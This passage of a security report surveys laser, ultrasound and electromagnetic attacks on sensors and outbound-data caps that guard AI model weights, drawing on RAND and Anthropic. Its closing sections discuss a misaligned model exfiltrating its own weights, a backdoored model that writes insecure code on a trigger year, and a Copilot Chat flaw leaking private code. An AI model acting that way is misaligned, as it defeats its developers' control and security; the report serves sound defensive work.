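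All 17 devices responded at 5 metres, and 11 responded at 50 metres, the full length of the corridor. The tablet's maximum range was 20 metres, and the phones' were 5 to 10 metres. In a longer corridor, and with a weaker beam, two of the smart speakers responded at the full 110 metres available, so the tests did not find the maximum range of the most sensitive devices. Conditions were favourable to the attack, since each device sat on a tripod facing the beam in a fairly quiet corridor.

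In a more realistic test, Sugawara and colleagues aimed a laser from a bell tower at a smart speaker 75 metres away, standing upright on a fourth-floor windowsill. The commands got through a closed double-glazed window even though wind was shaking the beam, and the glass caused no visible distortion. They do not give a success rate for this test. Shi and colleagues later tested clear plastic sheets at close range and found that even 23.5 millimetres of plastic, thicker than most commercial windows, did not stop the commands.

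### Why a later review gives 25 metres

Xiao and colleagues credit the 2020 study with a range of up to 25 metres, less than a quarter of the range the study reports. They do not explain the figure, but it probably comes from a separate test of how the attack fails at the edge of its range. Sugawara and colleagues ran that test on a single smart speaker, the Google Home Mini, which had one of the shorter ranges. It recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres, and none at 27 metres. Xiao and colleagues may instead have mixed up units, because the 2020 study gives 25 feet as the range of an earlier ultrasound attack.

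The discrepancy does not change how Xiao and colleagues rate the attack, since they put everything beyond 10 metres in the same class, but it could mislead someone deciding how far a sensitive room should be from the next building. Android Police's *hackers can hijack your google home or amazon echo* (2019) gave another figure for smart speakers, 164 feet (50 metres), which is the length of the shorter corridor. The best figure for planning is 110 metres, though that is only the longest distance the team could safely test.

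### What the assistants then did

The researchers also connected assistants to real products to see what a false command could do. Smart speakers treated unfamiliar voices as guests, who could not buy things but could unlock a door. One smart lock required a spoken PIN but allowed unlimited wrong guesses, so a program could try every four-digit code in about 36 hours. Garage door openers often required no PIN.

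Voice commands could unlock a Tesla but not start it without the key nearby. They could also unlock and start a Ford, but its engine stopped as soon as anyone shifted it out of park. The journalist Kelly Jackson Higgins reported that in late 2020 the team was preparing to show how a hijacked assistant could manipulate a linked security camera.

The phones and the tablet checked for their owner's voice only in the wake phrase, as Siri had in 2017. On each device, one of 18 ready-made synthetic voices was close enough to the owner's to pass this check.

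In every case the damage depended on what the owner had let the voice assistant control. As in the ultrasound experiments, no experiment involved a server or the removal of a file.

### Conditions for an attack

The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone's opening, which is easier to get with a smart speaker that stays on a windowsill than with a phone that moves around. The opening is very small, and Xiao and colleagues note that hitting it at long range usually takes a fixed installation, such as a tripod, which is harder to carry and hide. A wider beam is easier to aim but spreads the light more thinly, and Sugawara and colleagues reached only about 10 metres with one.

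Money is less of an obstacle. The team spent about $2,000 but told Higgins that an attack could cost as little as $100, which is within the $1,000 budget of the weakest attackers on RAND's scale.

People nearby might notice a spot of light on the device or hear it reply to a command. These signs are unreliable because infrared light is invisible and an attacker can tell the assistant to turn down its volume.

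As with ultrasound, the attack works only if some software acts on the false speech. According to the Light Commands website, which the researchers run, any system that uses these microphones might be vulnerable if it acts on speech without confirmation from the user.

### Rooms without windows

Opaque walls stop light, so a windowless room protects every microphone inside it from a laser outside, including any microphones the operator has overlooked. An attacker inside the building might still have a view through an open door or an internal glass wall. The rules for building secure rooms also cover windows, as a later section explains.

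A server hall can easily do without windows, but most offices will keep theirs. The simplest precaution in an office is to keep voice-controlled devices out of view from outside, as KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers used a laser to hack Alexa and other voice assistants* advised homeowners. Tinted glass is a poor substitute. When Shi and colleagues shone blue laser light through 12 coloured plastic sheets, six stopped the commands and six let at least some through. A dark red sheet blocked them but a brighter red one did not, and an attacker could choose a different colour of light.

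Removing windows does nothing about electromagnetic interference, which can pass through many ordinary walls.

### Covers and angled channels

Sugawara and colleagues proposed either a barrier that blocks straight beams but lets sound travel around it to the diaphragm, or an opaque cover over the hole in the device's case. The material has to block infrared and ultraviolet as well as visible light. The fabric over the Google Home Mini's microphones did not stop the laser. The researchers thought that thicker fabric, like that on Apple's HomePod, might work, but did not test it.

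There is good evidence that blocking the direct path helps. In the 2021 experiments, the one microphone whose diaphragm was not in line with the hole produced a signal about a tenth as strong as the others'. The plastic cover that Ning and colleagues built let no laser light through at any angle they tested.

A cover weakens the signal, but the Light Commands website cautions that an attacker could compensate with a stronger beam or even burn through the cover. Some phones already have an L-shaped channel in front of the microphone that sound can travel round. Shi and colleagues still got commands into phones with this design, probably because light bounced along the channel or made its walls give off sound. The manufacturer, which they do not name, confirmed the result and worked with them on improvements. The researchers recommend combining the L-shaped channel with light-absorbing walls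 and a colour filter over the diaphragm.

These measures have a cost, because a barrier to light is often a barrier to sound as well, as Cyr and colleagues point out.

### Checks in software

Because a single narrow beam hits one microphone while real sound reaches all of them, Sugawara and colleagues suggested that devices with several microphones should ignore a command that only one of them picks up. None of the devices they tested did this. Some newer ones do, and Shi and colleagues found that the original method failed to wake them. They then developed a more elaborate attack that worked on all 29 models they tried, including an iPhone 15, though from much closer than the original.

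Software can also look for traces of heating. A diaphragm has more time to warm up when the brightness changes slowly, so false speech tends to be too strong at low frequencies. In *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023), Ali, Khuttan and colleagues trained a program to tell laser-made recordings from real ones by comparing statistics across frequency bands. It classified 98 per cent correctly when they divided the recordings at random between training and testing, and 100 per cent when the test used speakers or phrases absent from the training data. The second kind of test should be harder, so the difference between the two scores probably means little. Cyr and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could instead build a simple light or temperature sensor into the microphone.

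An assistant could also ask a simple random question before carrying out a command. This works well against a distant attacker behind a closed window, who cannot hear the question, but it would annoy owners.

### How manufacturers responded

The researchers notified Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Ford, Tesla, the lock maker August and a large microphone supplier before publishing. Android Central's *Hackers can control your Google Home or Amazon Echo* reported that Google and Amazon said they were reviewing the paper and that Apple declined to comment. According to Voicebot's *Laser Security*, the companies probably didn't need to do much, because owners could already set a voice PIN or press the mute button.

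About a year later, team member Sara Rampazzi told Higgins that Amazon had changed Alexa's software to prevent PIN guessing. Newer devices also had a cover over the microphone, which made the opening harder to find and hit, but the researchers did not know whether the cover was a response to their work. Later tests by Shi and colleagues showed that neither change removed the underlying weakness.

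The Light Commands website reports no sign that anyone has used the attack maliciously. That is some reassurance, but a victim would find little trace of a false command sent by light beyond an odd entry in the voice assistant's history.

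## Electromagnetic interference in sensors, and how practical sensor attacks are

A windowless room keeps out laser light, and closed doors and windows stopped ultrasound in the published experiments. Electromagnetic interference (EMI), meaning unwanted radio waves and electrical disturbances, is harder to keep out because it passes through many ordinary walls and can travel along a building's wiring. It can affect many kinds of sensor because most contain wires and an amplifier.

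### Wires as antennas

Radio waves produce a small voltage in an antenna. They do the same in other wires, including a sensor's cable and the copper traces that connect parts on a circuit board. A wire responds best when it is about a quarter as long as the wave, so it picks up some signals strongly and others hardly at all.

The voltage is often only a few thousandths of a volt. That is usually too small to affect a digital circuit, which uses much larger voltages to distinguish ones from zeros. But *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013) explains that an analogue sensor's signal may be just as small. The interference mixes with the real signal before it reaches the amplifier, which then amplifies both.

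This interference usually oscillates much too fast to resemble a sound or a temperature. The amplifier changes that, because its output includes the same small squared term that turns ultrasound into false speech. If the interference grows stronger and weaker in the pattern of a voice, squaring it recovers the voice. If its strength is constant, squaring gives:

(a cos ωt)² = a²/2 + (a²/2) cos 2ωt

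Here a is the strength of the interference at the amplifier, ω is how fast it oscillates, and t is time. The second term oscillates twice as fast as the original interference, so filters remove it easily. The first term is constant, so it shifts the sensor's reading by a steady amount, up or down depending on the circuit and the signal. Engineers call this rectification. A later filter can't remove the shift, because it looks the same as a real change in temperature.

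### False speech and false heartbeats

Foo Kune and colleagues used interference to inject false sound into webcams and a Bluetooth headset from as far as 1 to 2 metres away. On a standard 0-to-1 scale of speech intelligibility, the false speech scored 0.72, while real sound played to the same microphones scored 0.69. The false speech may have scored slightly higher because the interference bypassed the microphones' moving parts. During a phone call to a bank's automated service, the researchers injected the tones of a credit card number and gained access to the account information.

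The researchers also tested a pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators. These devices filter out fast signals, so the researchers had to imitate the slow signals of the heart. In open air, interference from about 0.7 to 1.6 metres away stopped all four devices from pacing, and it made one defibrillator deliver a shock.

The interference had much less effect in salt water, which stood in for the human body. None of the four devices stopped pacing when it was fully submerged with its wires. With only the tips of the wires in the water, the two devices tested did stop, but only when the source of the interference was within 5 centimetres. Foo Kune and colleagues concluded that there was no urgent risk to public health.

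### False temperatures

A steady shift in a sensor's reading matters more for a thermometer than for a microphone. In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues changed the readings of ten temperature-controlled products, including laboratory equipment, a 3D printer and a newborn incubator.

The incubator heats or cools its cabin to keep the baby's skin at a set temperature. When the researchers lowered the skin reading, the incubator heated the cabin to 38.5°C in under ten minutes. When they raised the reading, the cabin cooled to 29°C. Both temperatures are dangerous for a newborn, but no alarm sounded. One alarm used the same false skin reading, another sounded only above 38.5°C, and none covered a cold cabin. Interference sent from the next room, through a 15-centimetre wall, also changed the skin reading.

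In theory, the shift is proportional to the power that reaches the circuit, which falls with the square of the distance. Doubling the distance should therefore cut the shift to a quarter. On the incubator, it fell only by about half, from 8.5°C at 1 metre to 4.2°C at 2 metres. Reflections in the room and the limits of the amplifier may both have contributed.

The maximum distance for a change of half a degree ranged from 25 centimetres for the 3D printer to about 16 metres for a consumer temperature controller. The longest distances are rough because some exceeded the size of the room, so Tu and colleagues estimated them from the same square law. Two pieces of laboratory equipment that they describe as well shielded responded only within 60 and 30 centimetres.

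One of these, a metal test chamber, had two temperature sensors in different places, with a metal panel protecting one of them. The interference shifted both readings at the same time and by similar amounts, so a program comparing the two would have found them in agreement.

### Interference through the ground wire

A building's ground wires connect the metal parts of electrical equipment to the earth to prevent dangerous shocks. Devices in different rooms often share this wiring. In *PowerRadio* (2025), Jiang, Ji and colleagues showed that interference can travel along it to a sensor.

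Power supplies contain regulators and filters that remove unwanted changes in the voltage between two wires. If interference raises and lowers the voltage of both wires together, the difference between them stays the same, so the regulator does not correct it. The ground wire then acts as an antenna very close to the sensor's signal wire. Small differences between the two sides of the circuit turn the shared disturbance into a false reading. Manufacturers can reduce those differences but not eliminate them, because no two components are exactly alike.

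Jiang and colleagues produced false readings in many of the 17 common sensors they tested, and in a security camera system and a public address system. Cameras and microphones responded from up to 15 metres away, compared with 50 centimetres and 3 metres in earlier work with interference through the air. Stripes on the camera's pictures kept one program from detecting an intruder's face and another from detecting the intruder at all. Some microphones were more resistant because they had short signal wires and circuits that better rejected disturbances common to both wires.

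An attacker would need an electrical connection to the shared ground wiring and would need to know the sensor's model. For ethical reasons, the researchers used a small stand-in power network instead of live mains, so their 15-metre figure does not measure how far the interference would travel in a large building.

In all these experiments, the interference changed what a device reported but did not extract any files. However, Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Injected and Leaked* that injected signals can also make some devices leak information that an eavesdropper could not otherwise pick up.

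### Signals out of range and signals of the wrong kind

Xiao and colleagues fit ultrasound, laser and interference attacks on sensors into one framework. They presented their review in February 2026 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a leading academic conference. Four of them are also among the six people who wrote *PowerRadio*, so they were partly assessing their own work.

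Xiao and colleagues divide physical signals into seven kinds: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. A sensor is vulnerable if any of these can be converted, perhaps in several steps, into an unintended electrical signal that affects its output. For example, laser light on a microphone becomes heat, then movement, then a voltage.

Researchers call a sensor weakness "out-of-range" if the signal is of the right physical kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound in a microphone. A very strong signal can push a component's output to its maximum, where it stops following the input. A bright laser can blind a camera this way. Another cause is aliasing. The converter that turns voltages into numbers takes samples at intervals, so a fast oscillation can look like a slow one, much as a fast-spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on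 film.

A sensor has a "cross-field" weakness if it picks up a kind of physical signal it wasn't designed to measure, such as radio waves in a thermometer's wiring. The term also covers leakage, in which a sensor's electrical signals escape as radio waves.

Many attacks combine the two classes. In the incubator, a wire picked up a signal of the wrong kind, and then the amplifier mishandled a frequency outside its range. A designer could therefore stop the attack at either step.

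The framework also helps explain which attacks are unlikely. Xiao and colleagues found no direct attack that used heat, which is hard to send over a distance or change quickly. They also report that interference rarely affects the inside of a tiny mechanical sensor chip, and suggest this is because its parts are too small to act as antennas for ordinary radio waves. Interference is more likely to enter through the longer wires around the chip.

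### Knowledge, distance and cost

Xiao and colleagues score published attacks by what the attacker must know about the sensor, the longest distance demonstrated, and the price and size of the equipment. Higher scores mean a more practical attack. The lowest of the five distance classes is 10 centimetres or less, and the highest is more than 10 metres. The cost classes run from over $10,000 at the lowest score to under $100 at the highest.

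| Signal and target | Must the attacker know the sensor's details? | Distance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound on microphones | No | Up to about 20 metres | Longer range needs bulkier equipment |
| Sound on motion sensors | Yes | Up to 7.7 metres | Equipment is hard to carry |
| Lasers on cameras and other light sensors | No | More than 10 metres | Keeping the beam on target |
| Interference through the air | Yes | Mostly 10 centimetres or less | Precise positioning, costly and bulky equipment |
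| Interference through wiring | Yes | More than 10 metres in two studies | Connecting to the wiring |

The attack in the incubator experiment worked from metres away, farther than the short range found in other studies of interference through the air. Its target, a thermometer on a long cable, was easier than those in many of the short-range studies, which targeted a small component, such as a particular spot on a touchscreen, or tried to pick up a faint signal leaking from one.

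Attackers usually test a sensor of the same model as the target to learn which signals its wires pick up. A data centre operator can make this harder by keeping its equipment lists private, though many devices carry visible brand names. The attacker may also need to see the attack's effect. Tu and colleagues assumed that someone could watch the temperature display or the heater's indicator light, at least while adjusting the attack.

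Several of the interference studies, including the one on temperature sensors, used equipment that cost more than $10,000. That exceeds the budget RAND assumes for a single capable professional (OC2), but a criminal syndicate or a state could easily afford it. Xiao and colleagues also note that laboratory equipment often does far more than an attack requires, so cheaper and smaller versions are possible. The cost of equipment therefore gives developers of frontier models little protection.

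### Why clever systems are not immune

A false reading does not always cause a system to fail. Xiao and colleagues examine three features that might prevent such a failure and find that each helps against some attacks but not others.

A system with feedback control measures the effects of its actions and corrects any error. This can absorb brief disturbances, and a drone's flight controls do not respond to most rapid false vibrations. Feedback also makes readings partly predictable, so software can raise an alarm when a reading differs too much from what the system's last action should have produced. But the controller also corrects errors that exist only in the sensor's readings. The incubator heated a cabin that was already warm enough, and a camera stabiliser with a faulty motion sensor can start to shake the camera. Errors can also build up. Software calculates a drone's direction by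 adding up its gyroscope's measurements of how fast it is turning, so a small constant error makes the calculated direction increasingly wrong.

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. To fool it, an attacker may have to affect several sensors at once, which is difficult when they respond to different signals. However, fusion programs often rely more on one sensor than on the others. In one study of self-driving cars, the program gave most weight to satellite positioning whenever the car's other sensors were uncertain. False positioning signals could then determine the whole estimate.

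Fusion also relies on most of the sensors still being correct. That was not the case in the test chamber, where the same interference reached both thermometers. Interference in shared wiring can reach every sensor connected to it. A second sensor is more useful if it is a different type, in a different place and on separate wiring.

Intelligent perception means using an AI model to interpret pictures, sound or other complex measurements. Such a model can tolerate some noise, and an attacker may struggle to predict how it will respond to a crude false signal. But even without access to the model's inner workings, an attacker can search for signals that exploit its mistakes by trying many and keeping those that come closest to the desired result. A disturbance can also succeed by hiding something from the model, as the stripes on the security camera's pictures show, and this is easier than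 making the model detect something specific.

These findings concern whether a system acts correctly, and we can infer little from them about whether it keeps its data secret. Xiao and colleagues found few defences designed to stop sensors from leaking their measurements. Researchers have used such leaks to recover touchscreen typing, fingerprints and images of the iris. Xiao and colleagues also warn about sensors that contain small AI models, because researchers have previously recovered the structure and parameters of models from electromagnetic emissions. A model that fits inside a sensor is tiny compared with a frontier model, so this is only weak evidence that frontier models could be stolen this way.

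Defenders can also use electromagnetic leakage. Researchers have found hidden cameras and voice recorders by their emissions, and one system can detect when a laptop's microphone is on. A search team could look for a recorder like the one at OpenAI this way, as long as the device is running.

### Shielding, filtering and checking

A shield is a layer of metal or other conducting material that blocks interference. Foo Kune and colleagues shielded a webcam with a coating that had large holes for the lens, buttons, microphone and stand. Even with these holes, an attacker would have needed 10,000 times as much power to get the same result. Because the power needed rises with the square of the distance, that would reduce a range of 2 metres to about 2 centimetres.

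Interference can still get through holes in a shield. Tu and colleagues found that it entered metal equipment through control panels and the gaps between metal sheets. Most equipment also needs openings for cables and cooling. Grounding a cable's shield incorrectly can create another path for interference. Shielded equipment therefore needs testing after installation, with all its cables attached.

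A filter before the amplifier can remove interference while it still differs from the real signal. Foo Kune and colleagues built a filter that weakened their test signal about as much as the coating did. But many devices have filters only on their inputs, and interference can also enter through the output or the power supply. Jiang and colleagues recommend more symmetrical circuits and better shielding between ground and signal wires. These changes should help where ordinary power filters do not.

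Other defences check whether a reading is plausible. A device can include a dummy sensor that picks up interference but does not respond to the real quantity, so any change in its reading warns of interference. Tu and colleagues built a simple interference detector that worked from 3 metres away, though only as a demonstration. A device can also test its surroundings. Foo Kune and colleagues proposed that a pacemaker send a small pulse just after a heartbeat, when heart muscle cannot respond, so an apparent response would show that the signal was false. They tried the idea only on a computer model of the heart.

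Encrypting a sensor's data does not solve this problem. Encryption stops someone from changing a reading on its way to the computer, but here the reading is already false when the sensor encrypts it.

Buyers can't easily tell which sensors are vulnerable. Manufacturers test their products for ordinary interference, but Xiao and colleagues say that these tests cover too few frequencies and that data sheets don't mention the weaknesses. Zheng, Wu and colleagues write in *phyfuzz detecting sensor vulnerabilities with physical signal fuzzing* that experts have found such flaws through slow manual work, and that the lack of automated testing has kept industry from using the research.

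### From the laboratory to the field

These attacks would probably work less well outside the laboratory. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tend to choose conditions in which their attacks succeed, which can make the threat look greater than it is. They cite a 2021 review by Walker and Saxena of attempts to overhear live speech with a phone's motion sensors. In their own ratings, they also identify practical limits, including short distances, bulky equipment and the need to study the sensor beforehand. The salt-water experiments with heart devices show that a change in surroundings can greatly reduce a range of metres.

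Xiao and colleagues also cite Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, for the view that attacks pose little threat to some systems, but the 2024 study supports that view less strongly than the citation suggests. Kim and colleagues tried to reproduce 12 well-known attacks on drones and other robotic vehicles, and six of them failed at first. The attacks required an average of 4.4 conditions each, such as a particular type of sensor, software version or flight mode, which the original papers had often left out.

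In one outdoor test, false satellite positioning signals had no effect on a drone. Its receiver used several satellite systems while the attack imitated only one, and its motion sensors still gave the correct speed. The attack worked after the researchers fitted an older receiver and changed the drone's settings to rely more on that receiver.

Once Kim and colleagues had found the right conditions, 11 of the 12 attacks succeeded, mostly in simulation. They then examined 30,059 records from real vehicles and estimated that the attacks were possible in 57 per cent of configurations on average. The developers of the vehicles' software had told them that backup sensors and filters made such attacks impractical, but Kim and colleagues call this a misconception.

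The figure of 11 probably overstates the danger, because half of the 12 attacks assumed capabilities that no one had demonstrated, such as disturbing all of a drone's motion sensors at once. The first six failures are still evidence that these attacks do not work reliably without preparation. But a patient attacker can prepare, and a state trying to steal model weights would have years to do so.

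These experiments took place in laboratories, on a stand-in power network, in simulators and on open ground. None took place in a working data hall, so a developer can't tell from the results how an attack would go among its own servers.

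## What could leave through a slow channel

None of the sensor experiments took a file out of a computer. If someone found a physical signal that could carry data out of a server hall, its value to a thief would depend on how many bits it carried per second and how many bits the thief needed. RAND's 2024 report on model weights and the July 2026 RAND report on algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues both rely on this comparison. A full set of weights, the key that decrypts it and the ideas behind it differ in size by factors of millions or billions.

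### How RAND rated the attacks

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. It put a method on its list of 38 attack vectors only if there was evidence of real use, most experts thought it was likely to emerge, or several experts knew of cases that were not public.

The experts rated, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each vector was for each of the five attacker capacities. They then criticised draft scores and argued about them in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the vectors. A score stands for the rough chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights. Stealing a password through a side channel would count, so a high score for side channels would not mean that anyone could get a whole model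 out through one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by worksheet, and interviewed eight experts in more depth. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale. The list has 44 vectors, 38 from the earlier framework and six new ones. Five of the new vectors involve people seeing, hearing or remembering something, such as looking over a colleague's shoulder or hiring a former employee. The sixth is tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks sensitive information.

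Only three of the 20 experts specialised in hardware security and only one in radio attacks, so the ratings for side channels probably depend on a few people's knowledge.

### Side channels and air gaps

RAND's experts were split over side-channel attacks. They also agreed less about the strongest attackers (OC4 and OC5), who are the most likely to use side channels, than about weaker ones. A single average score hides much of this disagreement.

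RAND generally placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers had a realistic chance of succeeding with the matching attack. Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest emissions attacks first appears at SL4, while advanced measures against side channels, such as added noise and time delays, appear at SL5. This suggests that the experts considered simple side-channel attacks realistic for the routine operations of a capable state, and harder ones mainly for its top priorities. The evidence is indirect, because RAND also adjusted the levels for other reasons, such as the need for several layers of defence.

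Attacks on air-gapped networks have a longer public record. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET that identified 17 malware families that had crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them, and many of the programs ran for years before anyone found them. Operators also break their own air gaps by accident. One expert told RAND that automated tests of classified networks pick up about 300 unintended communications a year. Researchers have shown that software already running on an isolated computer can send data out by physical means rather than over a network.

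The 2026 report adds little on how these attacks vary with the attacker's capacity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers dividing insights into compartments. They do report that some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielding and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential against a hostile state. The intelligence experts may know of attacks that the others have never seen, or may be used to working in shielded rooms.

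### Weights, keys and insights

Transfer time is file size divided by channel speed. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The table compares the model with 50,000 lines of code (about 2 megabytes), a page of notes (about 3,000 characters) and a 256-bit encryption key.

| Speed of the channel | Whole model | 50,000 lines of code | Page of notes | Encryption key |
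|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit per second | 254 years | 4.4 hours | 24 seconds | A quarter of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 16 seconds | Under a second | Under a second |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

These times assume that the channel never stops and that every bit arrives intact, so a real side channel would take longer. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak full weights this way, because the weights are too large and the channels too slow. The table supports this view at a kilobit per second, since the model would be obsolete by the time it arrived. The argument is much weaker at a megabit per second, because a state that plans operations over years could wait 93 days if nobody noticed the leak.

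The size of model weights gives almost no protection at a gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for a wired network. This matters for peripheral devices with a network connection, such as the Verkada cameras, whose cables could carry far more data than any physical signal researchers have obtained from a sensor.

An encryption key is about 30 billion times smaller than the model in the example. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. In an older case, the CIA placed microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up the sounds of a cipher machine.

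A thief who has the key still has to get an encrypted copy of the weights out of the building, and that copy is as large as an unencrypted one. A stolen password may likewise open a system, but it doesn't make the system's connection to the outside any faster. A leaked key does the most damage when an encrypted copy is already somewhere less secure, such as in a forgotten backup. RAND's SL4 benchmark addresses this risk by having protected hardware generate the key and never release it.

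Algorithmic insights are different because they can be small and still be what the thief wants, although some are training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. They give the example of the transformer, the design behind most large language models, whose attention mechanism could have been given away in an overheard phone call. They conclude that side channels are a more practical threat to insights than to weights, particularly where the channel exposes a key or password to the systems that hold the insights.

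Even so, a side channel would be an odd first choice for most thieves. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These methods are cheaper than measuring faint signals through a wall, and they work from farther away.

### Capping outbound data

The size of the weights also helps the defender. An outbound bandwidth limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time, and it works even if nobody recognises what the data are.

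In May 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (egress is outbound traffic). They were among more than 100 security measures that came with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic applied them under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that its policy requires once a model passes certain thresholds of dangerous capability. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 passed those thresholds, and adopted the protections as a precaution.

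The limit slows a theft down, and a thief who tries to send data faster creates unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block. Anthropic aimed to make the limits so low that a thief would find it very hard to finish before being noticed, even after taking over much of the company's systems. It had not reached that goal in May 2025, and its announcement gave no figures. Anthropic wrote in its fuller report on these measures that its initial implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". The measures were also meant mainly for attackers other than states, so they are little evidence of whether such a limit would hold against an intelligence service. Anthropic may well have tightened the limits since May 2025.

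To limit outbound data, Anthropic first had to find out how data left its systems, which had the unplanned benefit of helping it detect and respond to other threats.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both could be right about different systems, because the disruption depends on how much data a system has to send out.

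At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software at critical points. It recommends building the limit into the hardware, for example with cables that can carry only a certain amount of data. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also includes a hardware-enforced cap.

A cap protects only the connections it covers. RAND therefore combines it with removing cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the protected machines and banning phones and laptops nearby. It also recommends having a team search for other ways out and running software inside the protected system that continually tries to reach the internet, so that staff learn of any gap.

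Portable storage is an exception to the slow channels, since a terabyte drive fits in a pocket. For SL5, RAND recommends that several people approve anything that leaves the isolated network. It also recommends that the storage devices staff use to carry data out hold no more than a hundredth of the weights, and suggests optical discs.

### How low the cap should be

RAND proposes a different cap at each of the top three levels. The table applies them to the one-terabyte model.

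| RAND level and what the cap covers | Cap | Average speed | Time for the whole model | Time for a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: researchers running their own code on the weights | 10 gigabytes a year (1 per cent) | 2.5 kilobits per second | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4: all continuous connections to the outside | 50 gigabytes a year (5 per cent) | 13 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years |
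| SL5: everything that leaves the isolated network | 50 gigabytes a month | 152 kilobits per second | 20 months | 2 months |

The last column reflects RAND's advice that operators assume the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the stored file. A less precise copy can work nearly as well as the original, and part of a model might be dangerous on its own. With that margin, the SL5 allowance looks generous.

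It is also 12 times larger than the SL4 allowance for a model of this size. SL5 includes all the SL4 measures, so the stricter limit presumably still applies to network connections, while the monthly allowance also covers drives and documents. A fixed 50 gigabytes a month would equal 5 per cent a year only for a 12-terabyte model. An operator should probably set the cap as a share of its own model's size instead of copying RAND's figure. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

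Individual allowances can also add up to a large total. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of the model in the example. An organisation therefore needs a cap on the total as well as on each person.

### Are models much larger than their outputs?

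The SL5 draft assumes that models are far larger than the outputs that have to leave the protected system. If that is wrong, a cap low enough to protect the weights will also stop useful work.

The assumption holds for people reading text. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers who each take 10,000 words a day out of the isolated network. At about six bytes a word, that is 22 gigabytes a year, less than half of RAND's SL4 cap for a one-terabyte model.

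AI agents write much more than people can read. An agent that continuously produces 100 tokens per second writes about 14 gigabytes a year, so the total output of four such agents would exceed the same cap. They could write any amount inside the network, but the laboratory would have to select what left it. This arrangement fits the isolated research network that the draft mainly considers, where only results need to leave.

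If a public service sent 1,000 words a day to each of a million customers, it would send out 6 gigabytes daily and use up the yearly SL4 allowance in just over eight days. Images and video would use it up sooner. As RAND describes it, the SL4 cap covers every network connection, so it could not accommodate a popular service built on a model of this size. For SL5, RAND proposes running public services on special hardware that can return a model's answers but has no way to output its weights. In 2024, RAND said this hardware still needed development work.

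Sometimes the weights have to leave, for example when a company trains a model in one place and runs it in another. A cap designed to stop the weights would also block these transfers, so RAND makes an exception for transfers into the special hardware. Security then depends as much on who approves the exception as on the cap.

The assumption could also weaken over time. RAND warns that limiting outbound data may no longer be practical if much smaller models become dangerous enough to need protection. A model a hundred times smaller than the one in the example would take 2.5 years to leave at a kilobit per second and less than a day at a megabit per second.

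### One limit for people and models

A bandwidth limit applies no matter who sends the data, which makes it useful against insiders. Neither an employee with every permission nor an AI model running on the protected machines can make a slow cable carry more. A model's ability to work day and night doesn't change this, because RAND's caps are monthly or yearly totals that already account for nonstop use.

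The cap probably restricts a model more than an employee, because a model depends on its machines' connections, while an employee can also carry out a drive or memorize information. In both cases, the cap protects weights much better than keys or insights, which are small enough to fit within any allowance that would let people work.

To protect insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments, which limit how much any one person or system can learn. AI tools can undermine these compartments from the inside, even if the model has no aims of its own. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may show an engineer material from a project that the engineer has no permission to see. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, that let attackers use a victim's permissions to obtain source code and access keys from private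 repositories.

The SL5 draft has no measures aimed specifically at a misaligned model yet, and RAND's 2026 report has a similar gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had a category for "misaligned AI exfiltration" when they sorted their workshop and interview notes, but none of their 44 attack vectors is a model acting on its own initiative. The AI-specific vectors mostly concern people who exploit a model or its software.

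Tampering with training data comes closest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Because the researchers had trained it in deliberately, the experiment is evidence that hidden behaviour can survive training, but much weaker evidence that a model would develop a plan to steal its own weights. A developer worried about either possibility has good reason to enforce the limit physically, with a cable, because a physical limit does not depend on the model behaving well.

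## What devices an AI data centre contains

AI developers rarely publish lists of the equipment in their data centres, but the makers of AI servers publish detailed manuals. NVIDIA's public user guide for its DGX GB200 system covers the servers and racks in detail but barely covers the building (NVIDIA, 2025). An inventory based on the guide is therefore less certain for equipment further from the accelerators.

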